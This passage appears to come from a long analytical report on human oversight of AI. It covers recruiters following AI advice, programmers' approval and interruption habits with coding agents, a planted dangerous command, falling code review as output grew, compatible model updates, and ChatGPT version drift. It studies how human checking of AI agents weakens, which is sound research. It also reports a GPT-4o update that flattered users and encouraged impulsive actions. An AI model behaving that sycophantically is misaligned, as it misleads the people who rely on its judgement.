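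Dell'Acqua also estimates that recruiters performed worse because they followed the stronger AI more often. The estimate attributes the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups to how often they followed the advice, although the advice itself differed. The estimated effect on plain accuracy is also not statistically significant. The experiment gives good evidence that people follow an AI more when they know it is more accurate, and that they take longer when it is visibly fallible. It gives much weaker evidence that people perform worse with the more accurate AI.

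### Experienced recruiters

According to Dell'Acqua, the benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. Among the 113 who said they had considerable recruiting experience, the 75% accurate AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85% accurate AI by 1.0. Among the other 49, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. The perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 points for experienced recruiters and 17 for the others, because experienced recruiters overruled it more often. Recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before took 16 seconds longer per application with the weaker AI, while the others took 7 seconds longer.

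Dell'Acqua concludes that experts are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is poor and hurts when it is perfect. This is plausible, but the margins of error for these small groups are as large as most of the differences. Recruiters also rated their own experience after finishing the task. Experience doesn't guarantee independence in other fields. In the mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion* describes, moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, hardly better than the least experienced.

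### Programmers who stop approving every step

Programmers who use a coding agent can choose how closely to supervise it. Early in 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, still asked by default for permission before each action, such as changing a file or running a command. Users could switch on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they didn't like what it was doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how both habits vary with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750. Yet interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.)

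Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent, not a decline in oversight. Beginners approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The interruption rate is weak evidence for this. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. Beginners also stop the agent when they refuse a proposed action, though this presumably doesn't count as an interruption. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, their interruption rate of 9% per turn is no higher per minute than the beginners' 5%. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings of the time pushed beginners towards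 approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

Two programmers can have the same approval and interruption rates even if only one is watching for mistakes. For example, each might give an agent 1,000 turns of work with automatic approval and interrupt 90 of them. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 50 of each programmer's turns, one might interrupt 40 of those 50 and the other 5, about as many as she would by interrupting at random. To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know in which turns the agent went wrong, how many of those mistakes users stopped, how quickly, and how many ended up in the finished code. Comparing these numbers for the same people in their tenth and 750th sessions would show whether they had become less vigilant.

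Success rates can also help show whether less checking is justified. On the hardest tasks of Anthropic's engineers, the agent's success rate doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A later Anthropic report on about 400,000 sessions finds that people who know more about a task's subject succeed more often, although experts do only modestly better than intermediate users. The report counts passing tests and saved work among its evidence of success, and these can miss a fault that nobody tested for.

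### One dangerous command

Planting an error shows more directly whether people are paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

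Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it was announcing that an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most permission requests. The testers had no project to protect, so they probably read less carefully than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the command at random. If the command came after a fixed amount of work, testers who got through more requests may just have been those who clicked fastest.

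Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This is a better hint, because they are evidently willing to disagree with the agent on larger matters, though plans also give people more to disagree with.

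Checking can still work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. When errors are that common, reviewers have good reason to keep looking. The errors that remain may often be omissions, which are hard to spot because the clinician has to remember what was said and notice that it is missing.

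### Three times as much code

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

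The counts suggest that each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before, although these percentages make it look as though reviewers became careless. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, by which time there were 1.5 times as many reviewers. He and colleagues find the same for the median reviewer, who left comments on about three pull requests a month throughout while silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold.

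The company filled the gap with automatic review, which rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Late in the study it also began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review was the company's decision, not its reviewers' habit. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, finds that the best ones catch about a third of known defects and recommends that they assist human reviewers rather than decide alone what to merge. The test covered only one commercial product, and the other reviewers couldn't run the code. It also doesn't show how many defects a hurried human would catch.

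He and colleagues looked for signs of errors getting through and found none. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Both measures are crude, because a team undoes a change only after somebody notices the problem, and a subtle fault can go unnoticed for months. The researchers conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

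### Three reasons for checking less

Someone who checks less may be justifiably confident, inattentive, or overwhelmed by the amount of output. Each can lower the time spent per item and raise the approval rate, and they often occur together. The studies in this section separate them to different degrees:

| Cause | Closest study | Why it comes close | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified confidence | Dell'Acqua's recruiters | Everyone had the same 44 applications and knew the AI's accuracy, which Dell'Acqua varied at random | The two imperfect AIs may have made different kinds of mistakes |
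| Inattention | Anthropic's dangerous command | Anybody who read the short text should have refused it | The testers had nothing at stake |
| Too much output | He and colleagues' software company | Careful reviewing per person stayed level while the volume tripled | No experiment assigned the volume, and the researchers had no direct count of defects |

Confidence in the AI is justified if the errors that get through do too little harm to make further checking worthwhile, as in the calculation for a user whose AI is wrong on 2% of cases. In interviews, Anthropic's engineers said they tend to delegate tasks whose results are easy to check or where little is at stake. If so, they should check those tasks quickly, and a fall in the average amount of checking would partly reflect a sensible choice of tasks.

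When people check an agent less, it is hard to tell whether they are inattentive or have too much to check, because a long task generates many requests for approval. In Anthropic's data from other companies' software, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's explanation is that nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. People could also trust the agent more on complex tasks, but Anthropic's explanation is simpler.

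*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the causes of reduced checking in ordinary data. It follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines, though the typical pull request got no larger. In the same projects and period, approval of human-written code fell. The study attributes this pattern to habit under a growing workload.

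The fall for human-written code makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general. But a reviewer who had learned where the agent is reliable would also approve more of its code and comment less. Reviews took 3.5 times as long to complete, which suggests a longer queue, so workload may have contributed too. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of habituation in code review, finds that approval rates changed steadily and that the language of the reviews did not deteriorate as expected. The steady change in approval rates is consistent with either growing trust or fading attention.

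Researchers could separate the causes by planting the same defects in the changes given to reviewers with short and long queues, and telling some of the reviewers how often the agent errs. If reviewers with short queues still missed obvious defects, volume couldn't be the reason. If reviewers missed them only after being told that the agent was reliable, trust would be the likelier cause. A reviewer who skipped only the kinds of change the agent rarely gets wrong, and caught the defects in all the others, would have learned the agent's error boundary.

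## An update that is more accurate and makes the team worse

When a user learns where an AI fails, she learns about one version of it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that people can get worse results after their AI is replaced with a more accurate version. They give the example of a doctor whose classifier predicts hospital readmission with 95% accuracy. After a year, she knows that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developers then install a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Nobody tells her, so she keeps trusting it on those patients.

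### A new Marvin at round 75

To test this, the researchers used the factory game again. Marvin started out right 80% of the time and failed on objects that met two conditions, such as being blue and square. At the 75th of 150 rounds, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time. There were three forms of the update, shown here with an invented rule for the incompatible one:

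| Update | Old Marvin fails on | New Marvin fails on | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same boundary | Blue squares | Blue squares | None |
| Compatible | Blue squares | Small blue squares | None |
| Incompatible | Blue squares | Small red circles | Small red circles |

A new error is a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Marvin can have the same boundary and still be more accurate if the objects it fails on turn up less often.

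Players with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Compatible updates improved results. In the researchers' graph, players learn the first rule and level off, are disrupted by the update, then level off again.

In their workshop paper, Bansal and colleagues describe the drop without giving its size, but the payoffs show how large it could be. A player who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns $2.40 in 75 rounds with the old version and $2.55 with the new one. The upgrade is therefore worth at most 15 cents over those rounds, while accepting one wrong label costs 16. If a player loses money three times before she realises that Marvin now fails on small red circles, she is down 48 cents and needs about 240 rounds at the new version's higher earnings to make up the loss. If she never changes her habit, and a fifth of the objects are still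 blue squares, she earns 15 cents in 75 rounds instead of $2.40.

With these payoffs, the incompatible group could hardly have come out ahead. A smaller penalty for errors or a larger jump in accuracy might have reversed the result within the 75 rounds. The experiment shows that such an update can do harm, but not how often real updates do. It also had no group that played with the new version from the start, so it can't separate how much of the drop came from the old habit and how much from having any new rule to learn.

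Players probably notice new errors, which immediately cost them money, sooner than improvements. A player who keeps overriding Marvin on all blue squares after the compatible update earns nothing on each of them, whether or not Marvin was right, so she can't tell from her score that she could now accept its answers on the large ones.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If *A* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for replacing *h*₁ with *h*₂ is

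*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) · *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) / Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)),

where both sums run over all cases *x*. It is 1 if the update brings no new errors and 0 if the new version fails on everything the old one got right.

Suppose an old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and its user has learned to override the other 200. A new model is right on 900, but it is wrong on 80 of the 800 she trusts:

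| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right (she accepts) | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Old model wrong (she overrides) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 720/800, or 90%. If she keeps her old habit, she goes from accepting no errors to accepting 80. The AI's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, while the team's has fallen from 100% to 92%, assuming that she is always right when she overrides. With the payoffs of the game, she earns these amounts:

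| What she does | Wrong answers she accepts | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, overrides its 200 errors | 0 | $32 |
| New model, keeps the old habit | 80 | $16 |
| New model, accepts everything | 100 | $20 |
| New model, overrides its 100 errors | 0 | $36 |

A compatibility of 90% is no better than chance here. The new model is right on 90% of the cases the old one got right and on 90% of those it got wrong, so knowing where the old model failed doesn't help her predict where the new one will. Unless the new errors have a pattern of their own that she can learn, she would do best to ignore what she knows about the old model's errors and accept everything. A compatibility score therefore means little until we compare it with the new model's accuracy. If all 100 of the new model's errors had been among the old model's 200, compatibility would have been 100%, and her old habit would still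 have earned her $32.

The score also counts cases where the user never relied on the AI. Bansal and colleagues call an update globally compatible if it introduces no new errors, and locally compatible with a user if it introduces none on the cases where she trusts the AI. A globally compatible update is therefore locally compatible with every user. An update can also be locally compatible while introducing errors elsewhere. For example, a doctor who always works out children's doses herself isn't affected if the new version gets some of them wrong. The researchers chose the global measure because a developer with many users can rarely track what each of them believes.

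### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answers. The old version plays no part in this calculation, so nothing steers the new one away from new errors. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

*L*ᶜ = *L* + *λ* · *D*

*L* is the ordinary loss. *D* is the same loss on cases the old version got right and zero on all others, and the weight *λ* sets how much new errors matter. Suppose the new classifier gives the right answer only a 10% chance, for an ordinary loss of 2.3. With *λ* = 2, the total loss, *L* + *λD*, is 6.9 if the old version got that case right and 2.3 if it didn't. This is equivalent to training on the same data but counting each case the old version got right three times. As *λ* rises, the cases the update was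 meant to fix count for relatively less, so increasing compatibility eventually makes the update less accurate.

The researchers simulated updates on three datasets, for predicting whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether a patient will die in hospital. They trained an old classifier on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, without any penalty for new errors, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They tested both logistic regression and a small neural network, and used AUC to measure how well each one ranked the cases.

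| Classifier | Task | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

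All six new classifiers outperformed the old ones, but none was close to fully compatible with them. The size of the improvement is a poor predictor of how disruptive an update is. In predicting hospital deaths, both kinds of classifier improved a good deal, but one still got right 40% of the cases its old version had got right, and the other 76%.

These figures probably exaggerate what happens in practice. A classifier trained on 200 examples is crude, and few developers replace a system with one trained on 25 times as much data. The 40% is also odd. If the old classifier was right about 70% of patients, the new one must be wrong about at least 42% of all patients, even though it ranks them better. AUC depends only on the ranking, while compatibility also depends on the cut-off above which the classifier predicts a death. Some of the lost successes may therefore come from a shifted cut-off,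 which developers could correct without retraining.

When the researchers retrained the new classifiers with the penalty and varied *λ*, they got a curve of AUC against compatibility for each task. The curves are fairly flat in their first half, so developers can gain some compatibility with almost no loss of performance. In the second half performance falls faster, and the loss at high compatibility can be large. The flat part is plausible, because many classifiers are about equally good overall and differ mainly in which cases they get wrong, so a small penalty can steer training toward a more compatible one. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary for general readers by members of the team, proposes showing engineers these curves so that they can choose a tradeoff.

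Bansal and colleagues also tried two penalties that push the new classifier to imitate the old one. "Imitation" pushes it to match the old classifier's probabilities on every case, mistakes included. "Strict imitation" does this only where the old classifier was right. Both did worse than the penalty for new errors on all three tasks. Even strict imitation copies the old classifier's uncertainty. If the old classifier gave a right answer only a 55% chance, strict imitation pulls the new one towards 55%, while the penalty for new errors pushes it towards certainty.

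The simulations provide evidence that developers can raise compatibility, but they ran on datasets, and nobody was using the classifiers. The evidence that compatibility helps people comes from experiments with Marvin, whose rules the researchers wrote by hand. No experiment has shown whether users would notice if retraining with a modest *λ* raised a classifier's compatibility from, say, 66% to 75%.

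### Later ways to avoid new errors

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) address the same problem in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*, where they call new errors "negative flips". Their method, Focal Distillation, trains the new model to agree with the old one and gives more weight to the images the old one classified correctly. A similar approach did poorly in the 2019 simulations, but this one may work better because the old model is worth imitating.

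They also found fewer negative flips when the old model was an ensemble, meaning several networks whose predictions the developers combine, and the new model was no less accurate. This is probably because each network makes some mistakes that depend on chance details of its training, and combining several networks removes many of them. But an ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computing for every answer. *ELODI* (2022) describes a way to train a single model that aims for an ensemble's low rate of negative flips while using only one network's computing per answer.

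*ELODI* measures the negative flip rate, which is the number of new errors divided by all cases. In the example with 1,000 cases it is 80/1,000, or 8%. The compatibility score is 1 minus the ratio of this rate to the old model's accuracy, so here it is 1 − 0.08/0.8, or 90%. According to *ELODI*, negative flips include both borderline cases and mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence. The confident mistakes are bad for users because a warning based on the model's confidence wouldn't catch them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) is a more recent paper on the problem.

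These methods treat a new error as equally bad no matter which user encounters it. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) give the example of a doctor who mostly sees moles on the face. An update raises a skin-cancer classifier's overall accuracy from 70% to 90%, but the updated classifier is right on only 60% of face moles. The doctor may lose trust in the whole system, or she may not notice the problem and keep trusting it. To protect such a user, the researchers train a separate version for her that gives extra weight to cases from her history. They choose the weights by testing nine combinations on data held back from training.

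They measured the gain by the area under the curve that plots accuracy against compatibility. On records of ten students answering questions, where the task was to predict each student's answers, the average gain was about 23% and the median about 10%. One student's curve improved by more than 300%, while three got slightly worse. The gain tended to be largest for students whose records differed most from the rest, as one would expect, since ordinary training already suits a typical user. The students weren't relying on the classifier's advice, so the study doesn't show whether these gains lead to better decisions.

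Personalised versions would also create a problem that Hatherley (2025) describes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. When hospitals update their copies of a system separately, two copies can give different diagnoses for patients with identical data. With a separate model for each doctor, a patient could get a different recommendation from the same product by changing doctors.

### Habits that aren't worth protecting

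Avoiding new errors helps most when users know where the old version failed. Suppose a second user in the example never learned this and accepts every answer. With the old model she earned nothing, like the clerk who accepted every receipt. With the new one she accepts 100 errors and earns $20. The update halves the careful user's earnings, but the second user would lose out if the developers gave up accuracy for compatibility.

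The case for compatibility therefore depends on how many users are like the first one. Even in Marvin's factory, players hardly learned the rule once errors also occurred outside it. Before deciding, developers could check whether users override the old version's errors much more often than its right answers. If so, users have knowledge that an update could destroy. If they override both about equally often, accuracy is the better aim.

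Hatherley objects that compatibility can interfere with the purpose of an update. Developers often retrain a medical AI because its patients or records have changed since it was first trained, and a penalty for departing from the old version limits how far the new one can adapt. He also points out that nobody can calculate the compatibility score without knowing the right answers, which may be disputed in medicine. Sepsis, for example, has no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test. The first objection is weaker against Bansal and colleagues' penalty than against imitation, because their penalty applies only where the old version was right. If developers use recent data to judge whether it was right, the penalty doesn't protect outdated answers. Disputed answers are a problem for any measure of accuracy, but they matter more here because they could make a correction look like a new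 error.

He worries more that users can't see why an updated system gives a different answer. A doctor may enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. She can't question the system about the change, as she could a colleague, and she may assume that the newer answer is better. In the example with 1,000 cases, the two models disagree on 260, and the new one is right on 180 of those. If she knew nothing else, it would be sensible to prefer the new model, but she would then be wrong about 80 cases that she used to get right.

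### How quickly do users relearn?

If users relearn quickly, a better AI may be worth the disruption. In the example, the careful user earns 3.2 cents per case with the old model, 1.6 with the new one while she keeps her old habit, and 3.6 once she knows its errors. Compared with staying on the old model, she loses 1.6 cents on every case while she relearns and gains 0.4 on every case afterward, so she needs four later cases to make up for each one spent relearning. If relearning takes 100 cases, she comes out ahead only after 500. An update every 300 cases would leave her permanently worse off, even if each one improved accuracy by as much.

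Hatherley reads the Marvin experiment as showing that teams eventually return to their earlier level. The workshop paper reports only that performance "stabilizes again", which could mean at a lower level. Players also learned the result of every decision immediately, so the conditions for relearning were close to ideal.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five predictions with misleading confidence, especially confident mistakes, lowered people's trust over many later interactions. When the system was unreliable on one type of input, people lowered their trust for that type, which is the kind of adjustment users need to make after an incompatible update. But the drop in trust lasted, so a user who has adjusted to new errors may be slow to notice when the next update removes them.

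No later study seems to have repeated the Marvin design to measure how long relearning takes. The closest is *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), which tested whether people notice a change at all. In the experiment, 252 people used face-recognition software to search for other photographs of the people in American Civil War portraits. Each person did eight searches. Before each search, a program chose at random between a 2017 model and a much better one from 2021, without telling the participant. After each search, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search.

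Participants were right about whether the model had changed 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They said "changed" after 57% of real changes and after 62% of searches where the model had stayed the same. The models should have been easy to tell apart, since the old one returned an average of 378 results and the new one 20, and the screen showed the number for both searches. But the portrait usually changed too, so participants may have attributed differences between the models to differences between the portraits.

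The new model found 76% of the true matches in the database, compared with 54% for the old one. Participants found 63% of the matches in the new model's results and 56% of those in the old model's, and they were no better at avoiding wrong matches with the new model. Their behaviour still changed, though they didn't know why. With the new model, they spent about 17 seconds less per search and were more likely to call two photographs a match. Participants used both models in random order, so they never formed a settled picture of the old one, and nobody told them which matches were right. The study therefore doesn't test relearning, but it suggests that people who get no feedback may not realise they have anything to relearn.

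Announcing an update may help, though it doesn't show users where the new errors are. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of the Civil War site to switch between the two models for two weeks and keep a diary. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Their explanations of the difference contradicted one another. Some thought the new model was better at eyes and ears, while one trusted the old one to use more of the face. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

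An update may also affect people's trust and behaviour differently. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that changing an AI's explanations in an update didn't affect how readily people adopted its recommendations, though it could change their trust and satisfaction. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in an AI after an update made it worse, and another study in which telling people about an update helped to repair trust after failures. Repaired trust is useful only if the new version is reliable on the cases at hand. The doctor who hears that her classifier is now 98% accurate has reason to trust it more, including on the elderly patients it now gets wrong.

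## Chatbots that change under their users

In the Marvin experiments, the researchers chose the moment of the update and knew which objects the new version would get wrong. Companies that run chatbots revise them repeatedly, sometimes without changing the name, and users get no list of the new errors. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, made an early attempt to measure such changes. They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. For most of their tasks, the success rates were these:

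| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84% | 51% | 50% | 76% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a range | 84% | 35% | 31% | 48% |
| US medical licensing questions | 87% | 82% | 54% | 55% |
| Visual puzzles | 25% | 27% | 11% | 14% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | 1% | 38% | 23% | 14% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

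(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.)

Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself says it is very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general, and the table supports this.

### Lost ability or a change of format?

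The collapse in code came from a change of format. The June version of GPT-4 put quotation marks around its code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly, and the testing site rejected the result. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The update helped people who read the code in a chat, but a program that ran the output directly now failed nine times out of ten. Format also explains some of the gain on Wikipedia questions, because in March GPT-4 sometimes found the answer but didn't word it as the search software required.

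The loss on prime numbers is harder to interpret because the first version of the paper tested only primes. *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (TechTalks, 2023) reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found no such drop on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. They concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

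Chen and colleagues then tested 500 primes and 500 composites, and their results support the claim about June better than the claim about March. The March version recognised 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, so it was doing more than guessing. The June version recognised 2% of the primes and nearly all the composites.

Suppose a user had learned in March to trust GPT-4 when it called a number composite. On these questions, that answer was right 97.5% of the time in March but only 51% of the time in June, after the model was updated.

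Most of the loss came from a change in how the model responded to the researchers' instruction to think step by step. The instruction raised its accuracy by 24 points in March but by almost nothing in June, when its average answer was four characters long. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, only that it needed slightly different prompts to show them. This is a fair reply to the headlines, but a user who kept her old wording still faced new errors, because the error boundary depends on the answers she actually gets.

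The medical questions give a better idea of an ordinary update. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. It therefore made new errors on between 4.5% and about 8.4% of the questions, depending on how many changed answers went from wrong to right or from one wrong option to another. Some of the changes may be random variation between runs.

### An update that agreed too easily

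OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, another ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it now calls the wrong decision.

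Sycophancy makes a chatbot's approval weaker evidence that a plan is good. As an invented example, suppose half of a user's plans are good, and the old model approves 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. A plan it approves then has an 82% chance of being good. If the new model approves 98% of the good plans and 70% of the bad ones, the chance falls to 58%. The user can't see this change in any single answer, and she probably enjoys the approval. Ratings from users like her would favour the update, which may be why the trial didn't expose the problem. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often the model endorsed bad ideas, so the real size of the effect is unknown.

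The entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories and better problem-solving in science and maths. OpenAI later admitted that its notes had too little detail and that it hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle.

### OpenAI retires GPT-4o, twice

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 13 February, it removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5, followed by the GPT-5.1 models in March.

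OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that counts all ChatGPT users, the figure is low partly because free users couldn't choose the model. Users who opposed the retirement organised under the hashtag #keep4o, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* lists accessibility concerns among the objections.

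OpenAI reports that users gave two reasons in August 2025 for wanting GPT-4o back. They preferred its conversational style and warmth, and they needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model. The first reason is about personality, and a person can miss a chatbot's warmth and still know which of the new model's answers to trust.

The second reason comes closer to a lost mental model, since people who need time to move their work have presumably learned what the old model was good for. But the evidence that users could no longer predict the chatbot's competence is very weak. OpenAI's summary doesn't include the number of users who gave this reason, and they may have meant only that their prompts needed rewriting. Nobody seems to have asked users to predict which questions GPT-4o would get right, done the same for GPT-5, and checked both sets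 of predictions.

Complaints that a model has got worse are weak evidence that it has. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. If so, some users mistook their own better understanding of the model for a decline in it. Participants in Mohanty and colleagues' face-recognition study also often reported changes that hadn't happened.

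Some users may also not notice when a model is replaced. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions) continue with newer models. A user who returns to an old conversation still sees the previous model's answers and may judge the new model by them.

### Which model answered?

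At launch, OpenAI described GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system", which chooses between faster and slower ways of answering. Paying users could still pick a version themselves. The error boundary of such a system can move from one message to the next even when no model has changed.

Suppose a fast model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time and a slow one 95% of the time. The system sends half of these questions to each, for reasons the user can't see. Under the clerk's payoffs, accepting an answer makes money on average only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. If she knew which model had answered, she would accept the slow model's answers and override the fast one's, earning $1.50 per 100 questions. If she doesn't know, every answer has a 77.5% chance of being right, so her best policy is to override them all and earn nothing. Each model's errors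 may follow a pattern she could learn, but she sees a mixture of the two, which looks like the noisy version of Marvin that players hardly learned to predict.

The difference between modes can be much larger than this. In the Korean exam study, GPT-5.1 got nearly all the questions right when it could reason at length but failed most of them with reasoning switched off. ChatGPT's fast mode isn't necessarily the same as switching reasoning off.

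Routing can also make a system easier to predict. If it reliably sends hard questions to the stronger model, users may find that both easy and hard questions are answered correctly. This depends on whether the routing rule is based on something users can see, and OpenAI's release notes on GPT-5 don't explain how the system selects a model.

Chatbots sometimes switch models for reasons that have little to do with the question. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead, so the same question could go to a weaker model late in a busy day. In autumn 2026, OpenAI wrote that some subscribers might get GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol in the default settings of ChatGPT's Work mode.

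Some model switches depend on the subject. In October 2025, OpenAI said its router moved sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to models better able to handle them. This is a sensible use of routing, but a user may judge the rest of the conversation by an answer from a different model. OpenAI says ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask, but they have to suspect a switch first.

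A model's settings can change as well. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers in two modes because it had seen that users preferred faster replies. It also mistakenly shortened the Extended mode, which people choose for their hardest questions. OpenAI corrected this on 4 February, so for 25 days those users got less reasoning from the same setting than before.

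### Prompts that stop working

A prompt refined over weeks contains much of what its writer has learned about a model, such as which instructions the model needs. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested how well prompts keep working when a model is updated. They wrote four prompts that asked a model to label online comments as toxic or not, and ran them on five versions of GPT-3.5 released between March 2022 and September 2023. They treated each of the ten pairs of versions as an update and used two sets of comments, for a total of 80 comparisons.

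Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 cases, and in 33 of those it fell by more than five percentage points. On general internet comments, one update lowered the accuracy of the simplest prompt from 77% to 67% but raised the accuracy of a prompt with two examples from 73% to 77%. Another update made all four prompts more accurate on those comments and less accurate on discussions from GitHub, a site for programmers. Two users with different prompts or different kinds of comments could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about the same update.

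Overall, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. In 64% of these cases, the model gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated the question, so a warning triggered by inconsistent answers would have missed most of the new errors.

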